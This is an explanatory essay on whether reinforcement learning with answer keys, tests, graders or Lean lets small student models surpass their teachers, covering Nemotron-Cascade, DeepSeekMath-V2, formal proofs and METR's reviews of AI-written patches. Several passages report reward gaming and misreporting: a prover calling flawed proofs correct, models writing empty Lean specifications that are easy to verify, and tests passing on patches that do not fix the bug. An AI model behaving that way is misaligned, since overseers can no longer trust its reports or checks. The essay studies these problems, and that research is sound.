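| LiveCodeBench Pro, medium (April–July 2025) | Tests | 10.5 | 7.0 | +3.5 |
| IFBench | Program that checks constraints | 41.7 | 38.0 | +3.7 |
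| AIME 2024 | Answer key | 89.7 | 91.4 | −1.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Answer key | 83.3 | 87.5 | −4.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer key | 77.0 | 85.0 | −8.0 |
| GPQA | Answer key | 69.6 | 81.0 | −11.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Tests | 43.1 | 57.6 | −14.5 |
| ArenaHard | Judge model | 89.5 | 95.1 | −5.6 |

A program can score ten of these eleven tests, and the student is ahead on five of those ten. It is behind on ArenaHard, the only test that needs a judge's opinion. The usual explanation therefore fits which model is ahead on ArenaHard and in contest programming, but having a checker doesn't guarantee that a student will surpass its teacher.

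#### Which stage took it past the teacher

Wang and colleagues tested the student after every stage, which makes it possible to see where the gains came from.

| After this stage | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 66.1 | 63.1 | 81.1 | 68.3 |
| Preferences | 75.2 | 72.3 | 81.8 | 71.3 |
| Instruction following | 75.3 | 72.7 | 82.3 | 70.1 |
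| Mathematics | 75.2 | 72.4 | 83.3 | 67.6 |
| Contest programming | 78.0 | 74.8 | 83.5 | 70.3 |
| Software repair | 77.5 | 74.6 | 83.3 | 69.6 |
| R1-0528 (teacher) | 74.8 | 73.3 | 87.5 | 81.0 |

After imitation, the student scored about nine points below its teacher on v5 and ten below on v6. Reinforcement learning more than made up the difference. Most of the gain came from the preference stage, which used a learned reward model and no programming contest problems, and added about nine points on each benchmark. On v5, that stage was enough to put the student ahead of R1-0528. The stage that ran the student's programs against tests added 2.8 points on v5 and 2.4 on v6.

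This does not fit well with the usual explanation, which credits the checker. Most likely, the preference stage corrected a problem caused by imitation. The student had learned to reason at great length from a much larger model, and it often rambled, repeated itself or ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. After imitation, small and medium-sized models failed to finish 15–20% of their AIME solutions within 32,000 tokens. The preference stage limited responses to 12,000 tokens, and the reward model usually gave unfinished ones a low score. During this stage, the 8-billion-parameter version of the student reasoned at much shorter length, while its accuracy rose on easy, medium and hard problems. If this explanation is right, much of the nine-point gain came from ability the student already had but could not use within the token limit.

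This explanation may be incomplete, because the same stage added less than a point on AIME 2025. The table also leaves open whether a checker could have produced the same gains. NVIDIA had earlier tried mathematics and programming first and preferences last. It changed the order because a student that had been through the preference stage started from a higher level and needed fewer steps in mathematics. A checker also penalises a solution that never reaches an answer, so training on tests from the start might have recovered many of the same points.

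After the preference stage, the student led on v5 by only 0.4 points, about one problem out of 279, which is too little to show clearly that it had passed the teacher with a preference judge alone. On v6 it was still a point behind until it trained on tests. Reinforcement learning therefore took the student past its teacher in coding, and training on tests accounted for most of the final lead but less than half of the student's total improvement.

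#### Mathematics and knowledge

The student scored below its teacher on both AIME exams, by half a question in 2024 and a little over one question in 2025. These gaps are small, but by the usual explanation, mathematics should have been the easiest domain in which to pass the teacher, because its answers can be checked the fastest and most exactly.

Part of the reason is that DeepSeek had already trained R1 with the same kinds of checker, so access to one gave the student no advantage over its teacher. The student, a far smaller model, had to get more out of the same kind of reward. It also had less room to improve on its teacher in math, where R1-0528 already solved about 90% of AIME problems. R1-0528 solved only about three quarters of LiveCodeBench, so a developer willing to put more resources into programming could still find easy gains there.

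Developers may also stop training early on programming because programs are slow to check. In an earlier NVIDIA project, *AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), checking 1,024 mathematics answers took 3.9 seconds, while checking as many programs took 552 seconds, about 140 times as long. DeepSeek may have left more room for improvement in programming for that reason, but nobody outside the company can confirm it.

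The training problems also depended on the teachers. NVIDIA kept a mathematics problem only if the most common answer among up to eight attempts by the original R1 was correct, mainly to remove problems with errors. In programming, it removed problems that R1-0528 failed in all eight attempts. Both filters are sensible, but they also remove many of the problems from which a student might learn to do something its teacher couldn't.

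The gap is much larger on knowledge tests. Five stages of reinforcement learning raised the student's MMLU-Pro score only from 76.0 to 77.0 and its GPQA score from 68.3 to 69.6. Both tests are multiple choice and trivial to mark, but a small model has less room to store facts, and a reward can't supply the missing ones, just as filtering couldn't on trivia questions.

Besides size, a difference in training could explain some of the 11-point GPQA gap. Ultra's reinforcement learning included science questions, and its GPQA score rose almost ten points between imitation and the final model. Nemotron-Cascade had no science stage, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from missing knowledge and how much from missing practice. Giving the 14-billion-parameter model the same science training would help to separate the two.

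Another reason for the SWE-bench gap is that the benchmark grades fixes by running tests, while the student trained on a judge's rating of how closely its fixes resembled human ones. The task also requires reading long stretches of unfamiliar code, which is hard for a model with a short native context. When the student wrote many candidate fixes and used tests to choose among them, it scored 53.8%, still below the teacher's score from a single attempt.

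#### Were the test conditions fair?

For other companies' models, Wang and colleagues used officially reported scores where available and otherwise ran the models with recommended settings. The student had a limit of 64,000 tokens, and the other models they ran had at least as much. The student's scores are averages over eight attempts per problem in programming and 64 on the AIME. This setup doesn't obviously handicap R1-0528, but small leads between scores from different laboratories, such as the v6 lead of about six problems out of 454, deserve little weight.

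Prior exposure is harder to rule out. NVIDIA counted only programming problems published after August 2024, the cut-off for its own training data, but the Qwen3 base model came out in April 2025 and may have been trained on some of them. The best comparison is therefore LiveCodeBench Pro for April to July 2025, since most of its problems were published after the base model's release. The student leads there by 5.0 points on easy problems and 3.5 on medium ones, a larger lead than on the older tests, which suggests that exposure does not explain its success.

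The student remains erratic. Across 51 contests on Codeforces, a site where programmers compete for ratings, its average rating was higher than about 97% of human competitors' ratings. In one contest it performed like a player rated above 2600, but in another it solved none of the problems, even with eight attempts at each. Wang and colleagues found that it did well on problems that standard techniques could solve, and often struggled on those that required an unusual idea or experimenting with small cases.

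### Cold start, and why imitation comes first

Both students imitated R1 before they began reinforcement learning. The main reason is the cold start problem, because reinforcement learning teaches a student nothing on questions that it never solves. The same is true of questions that it always solves. With eight attempts and a chance p of success on each, the probability that a question provides any signal is

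1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸

| Chance of solving the question in one attempt | Chance that eight attempts provide a signal |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |

If imitation raises the student's success rate on a hard question from 0.1% to 10%, the student becomes about 70 times as likely to learn something from it. Imitation only has to make success frequent enough for the checker to find, even if the student still isn't good at the task.

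Nemotron-Cascade also dealt with the problem during training. After each pass through the mathematics problems, NVIDIA set aside those that the student had always or never solved. It returned a tenth of the unsolved ones in case the student had improved. About 90% of the remaining samples then contributed to learning.

Cold start helps to explain why DeepSeek found imitation better than reinforcement learning alone for smaller models. The small models that failed to improve on the AIME in its early experiments began to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer, and could not use the extra reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter comparison in *DeepSeek-R1* shows how large the difference can be even when reinforcement learning does work:

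| Qwen 32B base model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Imitation of R1 alone | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Cold start can't be the whole explanation for this model, since the model clearly learned something from its own attempts. A worked solution also contains much more information than a reward of 1 or 0. It gives the student a target for every token, including the tokens where R1 checks its work or responds to a failed approach. Without worked solutions, the student has to discover good habits by chance before the reward can reinforce them. A larger base model is more likely to discover them.

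DeepSeek compared imitation with reinforcement learning alone, not with a combination of the two. Many developers still took its result as advice to use reinforcement learning only on the largest models. In the Llama-Nemotron family, NVIDIA used reinforcement learning for reasoning only on Ultra, the largest model.

Chen and colleagues tested the combination on DeepSeek's 7- and 14-billion-parameter students. They started with mathematics problems and an answer key, allowed longer responses as training went on, and later removed problems that the model solved in more than 6 of 16 attempts. The table shows the result of this stage, before any reinforcement learning on code.

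| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, imitation only | 55.5 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| 7B, after mathematics training | 69.0 | 53.6 | 44.4 |
| 14B, imitation only | 69.7 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| 14B, after mathematics training | 78.6 | 67.4 | 58.9 |
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 70.0 | 65.9 |

The gains are large and extend to programming, for which the models had received no reward at this stage. The larger model nearly caught up with R1 in mathematics, but further training on code brought its LiveCodeBench score only to about 61. This student was the same size as Nemotron-Cascade, came from the same company and trained with the same kinds of checker, so the checkers alone cannot explain why only Nemotron-Cascade, the later student, passed its teacher in programming. Nemotron-Cascade also had a newer base model, many more worked solutions, the preference stage and a stronger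 teacher.

### Does reinforcement learning teach anything new?

Yue and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), raised a more basic objection. They compared models before and after RLVR. The trained models did better with a single attempt per problem (pass@1), but as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the original models caught up and often solved more problems. They concluded that RLVR mostly makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already reach, and may reduce the range of problems it can solve. They found that distillation, by contrast, can extend that range because it brings in reasoning from another model.

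Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@64. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each of ten problems. Its pass@1 is 20%, but with 64 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve all ten. After training, it solves eight of them 90% of the time but no longer produces the approach that worked on the other two. Pass@1 has risen to 72%, while pass@64 has fallen from nearly 100% to 80%.

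Even if the objection is entirely right, a student can still surpass its teacher at pass@1. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student averaged 55.5% on AIME 2024 with one attempt, but its majority vote reached 83.3%, above R1's single-attempt score of 79.8%. Training that only made the student give its most common answer every time would have put it ahead of R1. Chen and colleagues raised the same model to 69.0%, still well below its majority-vote score before training. The 14-billion-parameter model reached 78.6% after training, compared with 80.0% by majority vote before it.

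The objection matters more for problems that the original model almost never solves. Chen and colleagues disagree with Yue and colleagues about these problems. Chen's team found that its models kept a substantial lead over the imitation-only versions from pass@64 up to pass@1024 and solved problems that had previously been out of reach. If RLVR only made existing solutions more frequent, that lead should have shrunk towards zero as the number of attempts grew.

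Yue and colleagues mostly studied models that went straight from pre-training to RLVR, while Chen and colleagues started with models that had already learned R1's way of reasoning and trained them on increasingly hard problems. Imitation may give a student useful methods that reinforcement learning then helps it combine. If so, both findings could be right about the models they cover.

When k is very large, a high pass@k score on the AIME can also make a weak model look more capable than it is, because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would have a 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or 64%, chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts, and a model with a rough idea of the answer would do better still. Yue and colleagues examined some solutions by hand to guard against this, but programming problems are a more reliable check because a random program has almost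 no chance of passing a good set of tests.

Later evidence suggests some widening but doesn't settle the matter. When Wang and colleagues trained an intermediate 14-billion-parameter model on software repair and showed it the right files, its chance of fixing a fault in one attempt rose from 41.7% to 43.0%, and its chance of fixing it at least once in four attempts rose from 55.8% to 58.6%. Pure sharpening would usually raise the first number more than the second. But the differences are small, and four attempts are far too few to show what a model can never do. In mathematics, their 8-billion-parameter models improved from about 30% to 40% on the hardest AIME problems once they could use longer responses. An early version of the model had solved these problems less than 30% of the time, so it may already have been able to solve some of them.

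The choice of training problems also limits what these experiments can show. Both NVIDIA projects removed programming problems that the teacher failed in all eight attempts. A teacher can fail eight times on a problem it is able to solve, since a model with a 5% chance of success would do so about two thirds of the time. Still, the students practised mainly on problems their teachers could already solve, and passing the teacher on such problems mostly requires greater reliability. Solving problems that the teacher can't solve in any number of attempts would be stronger evidence that a student had learned something new, but neither project tested for this.

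### Nemotron-Cascade 2

NVIDIA extended the method to newer teachers a few months later. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026) started from a base model with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek-V3.2 and its reasoning variant, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, generated about 3.7 million mathematics solutions for its training, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B generated several hundred thousand more. Speciale also generated 816,000 examples of writing and checking proofs.

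The main addition was that the student learned partly from earlier versions of itself. Training on one domain after another can damage what a model learned earlier, so Yang and colleagues kept the intermediate version that was best in each domain and used these versions as teachers in on-policy distillation. This can recover lost skills without an outside model, but an intermediate teacher can only pass on what it had already learned from reinforcement learning or the original teachers.

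The model scored 35 out of 42 on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It also reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics and the ICPC World Finals, a university programming contest. Among models with openly available weights, only Speciale had done this before, and it has more than 20 times as many parameters. The student thus reached the same medal level as one of its teachers, but medals are too coarse to show whether it surpassed that teacher. Yang and colleagues do not compare the two models test by test, so this is weaker evidence that a student can surpass its teacher than the first Nemotron-Cascade offers, although this student is much stronger.

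Their results make it easier to see what the training changed, because NVIDIA had already released another model, Nemotron-3-Nano, built on the same base. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is a model of similar size.

| Test | Nemotron-3-Nano | Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 68.3 | 87.2 | 74.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 89.1 | 92.4 | 91.9 |
| GPQA | 73.0 | 76.1 | 84.2 |
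| MMLU-Pro | 78.3 | 79.8 | 85.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.8 | 50.2 | 69.2 |
| ArenaHard v2, creative writing | 63.2 | 78.7 | 66.3 |

With the same base model, the new training added 19 points in contest programming but only 3 on GPQA and 1.5 on MMLU-Pro. Yang and colleagues attribute the weak knowledge scores to pre-training and call for more pre-training on knowledge-intensive material. In the first Nemotron-Cascade, reinforcement learning also improved programming scores far more than knowledge scores, although a program can grade both kinds of test.

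Creative writing fits the pattern less well. It has no checker, yet the score rose by more than 15 points and ended far above that of the Qwen model, which was better at knowledge and most tool-use tasks. A judge model assigned the score, so some of the rise may reflect a closer match to what the judge scores highly rather than better writing.

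## Written mathematical proofs: training against a learned grader

Grading with an answer key checks only the final answer. Crossing out both sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but the same method fails on nearly every other fraction. A model trained against an answer key can likewise be rewarded for invalid reasoning, so it may score well in contests and still write invalid proofs. Many theorems, such as the theorem that there are infinitely many primes, also have no final answer to compare, so the grader has to check the argument itself.

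A proof in ordinary language is easier to check than a short story, because mathematicians usually end up agreeing on whether it is valid. But it is only partly checkable, since no rule-based program can decide whether it is valid. A reader has to work out what each sentence means, fill in the steps the writer skipped as obvious, and judge whether they really are. DeepSeek left written proofs out of R1's training for this reason, but in November 2025 it released a model trained on them, with another model as the grader.

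### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to grade and to prove

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, started with the grader. They collected 17,503 contest problems that call for proofs, had an existing DeepSeek model write and repeatedly revise its attempts, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound one with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. A language model then learned to grade through reinforcement learning. It read each proof without a reference solution, listed any faults and gave a score. As long as it kept to the required format, its reward was

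1 − |grader's score − expert's score|

Under this reward, a grader that gives a flawed proof 0 receives full reward even if none of the faults it lists exist. The mathematicians therefore scored some of the grader's written analyses too, and another model, the meta-verifier, learned from those scores to judge whether the reported faults exist and justify the grade. Shao and colleagues then multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality of the analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grader's scores for proofs stayed as accurate as before. Because the grader was trained on the meta-verifier's ratings, part of the rise may only show that it learned what the meta-verifier rates highly.

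The prover then trained with the grader's score as its reward. When it had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the grader easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues responded by making an honest assessment part of the reward:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of self-score × quality of self-assessment

The grader scores the proof, and the accuracy of the self-score is 1 minus the absolute difference between the two scores. If the meta-verifier gives the self-assessment full marks for quality, the rewards are as follows.

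| Grader's score for the proof | Prover's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The prover receives some reward for a failed proof if it reports the failure accurately, and none if it claims success. Its best strategy is to find and repair any faults before finishing.

As the prover improved, its mistakes became subtler and the mathematicians needed longer to find them. Shao and colleagues replaced the mathematicians by using more computation for grading. The grader analysed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every analysis that reported a fault. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no reported faults, the proof received 1. The researchers sent unclear cases to an expert or dropped them.

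This works because confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. If a single analysis has a 10% chance of spotting the fault, 64 independent analyses will all miss it about 0.1% of the time. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with expert judgment, but they don't give an error rate. If the grader consistently misses some kind of fault, repeated analyses don't help, and a proof with that fault will enter the next round's training data labeled as perfect.

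### Contest results and who scored them

For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs, analysed each one 64 times, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 analyses. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six and earned partial credit on another. Both results were at gold-medal level. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human competitor scored 90.

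Mathematicians working with DeepSeek scored these proofs after the contests were over, so the results are not official. They have some outside support. On IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems, experts gave DeepSeekMath-V2 80.2%, and Yang and colleagues at NVIDIA got 78.6% when they reran it with a model as judge. The scores were further apart on the harder half of the problems, at 61.9% from the experts and 57.7% from the judge, and the judge was itself a DeepSeek model. DeepSeekMath-V2 also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems, but that comparison deserves less weight because the scores came from the same grader that was used to train the prover.

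#### A small student of DeepSeekMath-V2

*QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeekMath-V2 as the teacher of a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of the teacher's size. The student first imitated 7,500 of the teacher's proofs, including incorrect ones. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which the open model GPT-OSS-20B scored its proofs from 0 to 7 against rubrics written by Gemini 3 Pro. IMO-AnswerBench, in the last column, has final answers that can be checked against a key.

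| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B before training | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After imitation | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
| The same, with extended search | 56.9 | 62.6 | 76.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (grader in training) | 38.3 | 38.4 | 61.5 |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 (teacher) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 75.8 |

With extended search, the student appears to match its teacher and scores slightly higher on two tests. But the search used about 2 million tokens per problem, 22 times as many as a single attempt, and the teacher's scores don't include a comparable search. Without extended search, the student scores 16 to 18 points below the teacher on proofs. The student with search is a cheap way to get good proofs, but it has not surpassed its teacher under comparable conditions.

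On ProofBench, reinforcement learning took the student from five points behind GPT-OSS-20B, the model that graded it during training, to more than six points ahead, although both final scores have a spread of three to four points. A student can apparently learn to write better proofs than its grader can, at least when the grader has a good rubric to follow. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the rubrics and judged the final tests, so the student may have benefited from learning Gemini's preferences. An experienced human evaluator who reviewed a sample found no clear reward hacking and only one large disagreement with Gemini's scores.

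### Where the ceiling lies

DeepSeekMath-V2's training started from the mathematicians' scores, so mistakes in those scores could limit all the training that follows. The prover could also stop improving because the grader keeps accepting the same kinds of bad proof. Even if the scores and the grader are both good enough, the prover might be unable to find a proof.

So far, little evidence suggests that human labels are the limit. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had experts judge 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral-exam level, and compared their verdicts with those of leading models. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs but rejected only 38% of the invalid ones. Kong, Wu and colleagues then trained a 35-billion-parameter grader on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs, and accepted a proof only if eight separate passes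 agreed. On 94 proofs kept out of training, the grader accepted 79% of the valid ones and rejected 85% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 accepted 63% and rejected 80%, although it writes far better proofs than the small model did before training. The experts' labels therefore contained much that GPT-5.5 had not learned, and the trained grader still disagreed with them often enough that it had more to learn from them.

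Better prompts can fix some of the graders' mistakes without new labels. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi et al., 2026) found that graders often repeat a flawed step and approve it, or supply a missing argument themselves and then credit the proof with it. An automated search produced 12 prompts that together let GPT-OSS-120B catch nearly all of 140 errors, while the strictest single prompt caught 108. One of the 12 makes use of the graders' habit of filling gaps by asking the model to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair is substantial. Prompts this strict also reject many correct proofs, so the final method takes a vote among several kinds of prompt.

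Systematic errors remain after such voting. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave three models a reference solution and passed a proof only if all three accepted it. Human graders had failed about one in seven of the proofs that passed. A grader may also be worse at judging proofs written by related models. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a grader built on OpenAI's o3 that made the most errors on proofs written by o3. In DeepSeekMath-V2, the prover starts each round as a copy of the grader, so the two are likely to share blind spots.

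The 2026 IMO provided a test with official graders. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's entry, which was built largely on DeepSeekMath-V2's reward but without the part that rewards honest self-assessment. The entry scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal cut-off, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. The system's own graders and a jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had both estimated about 32 points, because they gave too much credit to the two failed proofs.

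In a separate audit, Moshkov and colleagues found a proof that used an invalid symmetry argument to reach a false conclusion, yet received full marks in all 24 judgments by three versions of NVIDIA's model. Even if each judgment had a 90% chance of missing the fault, 24 independent judgments would all miss it only 8% of the time. The outside jury gave the proof 0, so graders from other companies can help, although at the IMO they shared the error.

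Still, the grader's errors probably didn't cause most of NVIDIA's lost points. The system accepted a proof only if it received 16 perfect judgments, and neither failed proof did. It kept searching until time ran out, then submitted the best it had. About four hours after the deadline, it found a better proof for one of the problems, which independent mathematicians unofficially scored 4 out of 7. Shao and colleagues similarly report that when DeepSeekMath-V2 failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its own proof. The main limit on olympiad problems therefore seems to be finding the proof. On more advanced mathematics, where graders miss more, their systematic errors may become a limit before the difficulty of finding proofs does.

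Better experiments could separate the three explanations. Several mathematicians could independently grade the same proofs to test the labels. If the trained grader disagreed with them no more often than they disagreed with one another, and retraining on their consensus improved the prover, the original labels would have been limiting the prover. Outside mathematicians could also score samples throughout the prover's training to test the grader. If the grader's scores kept rising while the mathematicians' scores did not, the prover would be learning to exploit the grader. If both sets of scores levelled off, and neither a different grader nor better labels helped, the limit would be in the prover.

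### Formal proof as a checker

The experiment on the grader is much easier to run if a program can supply the correct verdicts. This is possible in Lean, a language in which proofs are explicit enough for a program to check every step. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) replaced some of Lean's verdicts with a learned model's predictions while training a prover with 8 billion parameters. By step 250, the share of invalid proofs accepted had risen to 74% for one weak predictor and 99.6% for another. A stronger combination, in which Lean still supplied about 43% of the rewards, improved the prover. It also rewarded some valid proofs for which Lean had withheld the reward. The learned grader was useful mainly because it worked alongside an exact checker.

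Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that an equation has no solutions for any exponent n above 2, but mistakenly adds the condition that n is below 2. No number meets both conditions, so the statement is trivially true, and Lean will accept a one-line proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) warns that models can exploit this by writing weak or empty specifications that are easy to verify. A person still has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, but no longer has to read the proof.

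#### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's proof, published in 1995, runs to 129 pages and took months to verify, as Bailey (2026) recounts in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*. The version that Wiles submitted in 1993 contained an error, which he repaired with Richard Taylor. The proof is an extreme case of partial checkability because very few people can judge the argument, and they can miss errors.

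In August 2026 a team of AI agents at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had been formalising a more modern proof, writes in *FLT* (2026), on the blog Xena, that the agents followed a 1995 exposition of the Wiles–Taylor argument. They divided it into about 29,500 intermediate theorems that Lean could check separately. A mistake in one of those intermediate statements could waste effort but could not make the final theorem false, because Lean also checks that the final theorem follows from them. It remained to check that the final statement really was Fermat's, and a comparison program confirmed that it matched the version in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

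That statement is unusually easy to read because it involves only whole numbers and powers. For a theorem about more elaborate objects, a reader would also have to check many definitions, so Lean would leave more to human judgment.

Lean can also be wrong. In September the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), which shows a bogus proof of a few lines that Lean 4.33.1 marked as checked. The bug that let it through affected every stable version up to that one. The bug does not show that Anthropic's proof is wrong, and Lean's developers could fix it with a patch. A blind spot spread across a language model's parameters is much harder to correct.

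The translation took 11 days and produced 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as Mathlib contains, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group whose members helped build the platform for it. The agents generated about six billion tokens, compared with 2.3 billion for NVIDIA's attempt at six olympiad problems in ordinary language. According to Anthropic's technical note, the code is not yet in a form suitable for Mathlib, so other mathematicians can't simply build on it there. The agents also started with a published proof and an agreed formal statement. For most theorems a student might train on, somebody would first have to write the formal statement and check that it means what it should.

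## Software engineering: what tests check and what they miss

Tests serve roughly the same purpose for a program as a formal statement does for a Lean proof. Someone writes down in advance what counts as success, and a computer checks whether the program or proof meets that standard. But a formal statement can cover every case at once, while most tests cover a single input.

What tests miss matters little in contest programming. The problem specifies the input, the required output and the limits on time and memory. The program has no other purpose, and nobody will have to read it again. If the tests are thorough, a program that passes them has done nearly everything the task requires.

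A change to real software also has to fit into code that other people will read, repair and extend. A project's maintainers, the people responsible for it, decide whether to merge a proposed change, called a patch. They usually want the patch to pass the tests, but they also consider many other things.

### A patch that passes every test

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes one example in its *Research Update* (2025). The task came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with 8 million lines of code, which had a request for a function that extracts part of a text, counting characters as a reader sees them. A family emoji looks like one character, but a computer stores it as several, so a simpler function might cut it in half. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a function that passed all 26 of the maintainers' tests, including ones with Hindi and Chinese text and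 emoji in various skin tones. METR considered it functionally identical to the version the project had accepted.

METR still judged that the patch could not be merged as it was. The model had written new code to count the characters, although the library already had a function for that, and had added redundant checks on the inputs. One line handles a count of zero, although the line before it always makes the count at least one. The patch also had formatting problems, inadequate tests of its own and documentation below the project's standard. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems. None of them changes what the function returns for valid input, which is nearly all the tests check.

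### What reviewers rejected

METR's own staff reviewed that patch and 14 others. The patches were written for requests to stdlib-js and Hypothesis, a Python testing library. Human maintainers had taken an average of 1.3 hours on each request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 such requests without seeing the tests, and its patches passed the tests 38% of the time. Four of the 15 reviewed patches had passed, and none of the 15 was ready to merge.

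| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Inadequate tests of its own | 10 | 4 |
| Poor or missing documentation | 8 of 9 that needed it | 3 |
| Formatting or type errors | 8 | 3 |
| Other problems of code quality | 7 | 2 |

Apart from the first row, the two groups look similar. Four patches are a very small sample, but they suggest that passing the tests is weak evidence about the rest of the work. METR estimated that these four needed 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the time the maintainers spent on the average request. METR's reviewers did not maintain either project, and both projects have strict standards, so other reviewers might have been more generous.

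For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. They said whether they would merge each patch and, if not, why. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch.

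The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches and roughly a third to a half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. METR divided the AI acceptance rates by 68% to allow for the maintainers' strictness, and concluded that about half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. With the same adjustment, the models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the tests.

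The maintainers refused some patches over style, such as verbose code or a disregard for the project's conventions. They refused others because the patch broke other code or did not properly fix the bug, ordinary errors that the tests had missed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches from it that had passed without fixing the bug. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality.

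These results don't show a fixed limit on what models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after review. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the problems. All five models are also more than a year old. However, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the review easier to pass.

Neither study compares a student with its teacher, but the later one shows that a lead on tests can disappear when maintainers review the code. METR estimated how long a task, measured in human working time, each model can complete half the time. GPT-5 was slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4 when success meant passing the tests (39 minutes against 35), but behind when it meant being accepted by maintainers (2 minutes against 4). METR warns that these estimates are unstable, but the reversal fits its finding that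 GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than the Claude models'. A student could likewise overtake its teacher on SWE-bench and still write patches that maintainers accept less often than the teacher's.

### When the tests are wrong

SWE-bench Verified exists because many of the tests in the original SWE-bench were unreliable. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) recounts that 93 developers screened 1,699 of the original tasks and flagged 61% for tests that could reject a valid solution. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from those that passed the screening. A year later, researchers found that the tests for 26 of the 500 accepted wrong patches.

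When tests are too strict, it is often because a programmer wrote them to confirm one specific change rather than to define what every solution must do, as OpenAI explained in July 2026. For example, a test might require an exact error message that isn't in the bug report.

If a test rejects a correct solution, the student learns to avoid it. If the test rejects every correct solution the student can find, the student gets no useful signal from that task, as in a cold start. Accepting an incorrect solution is usually worse, as Rad and colleagues found, because training then reinforces the mistake.

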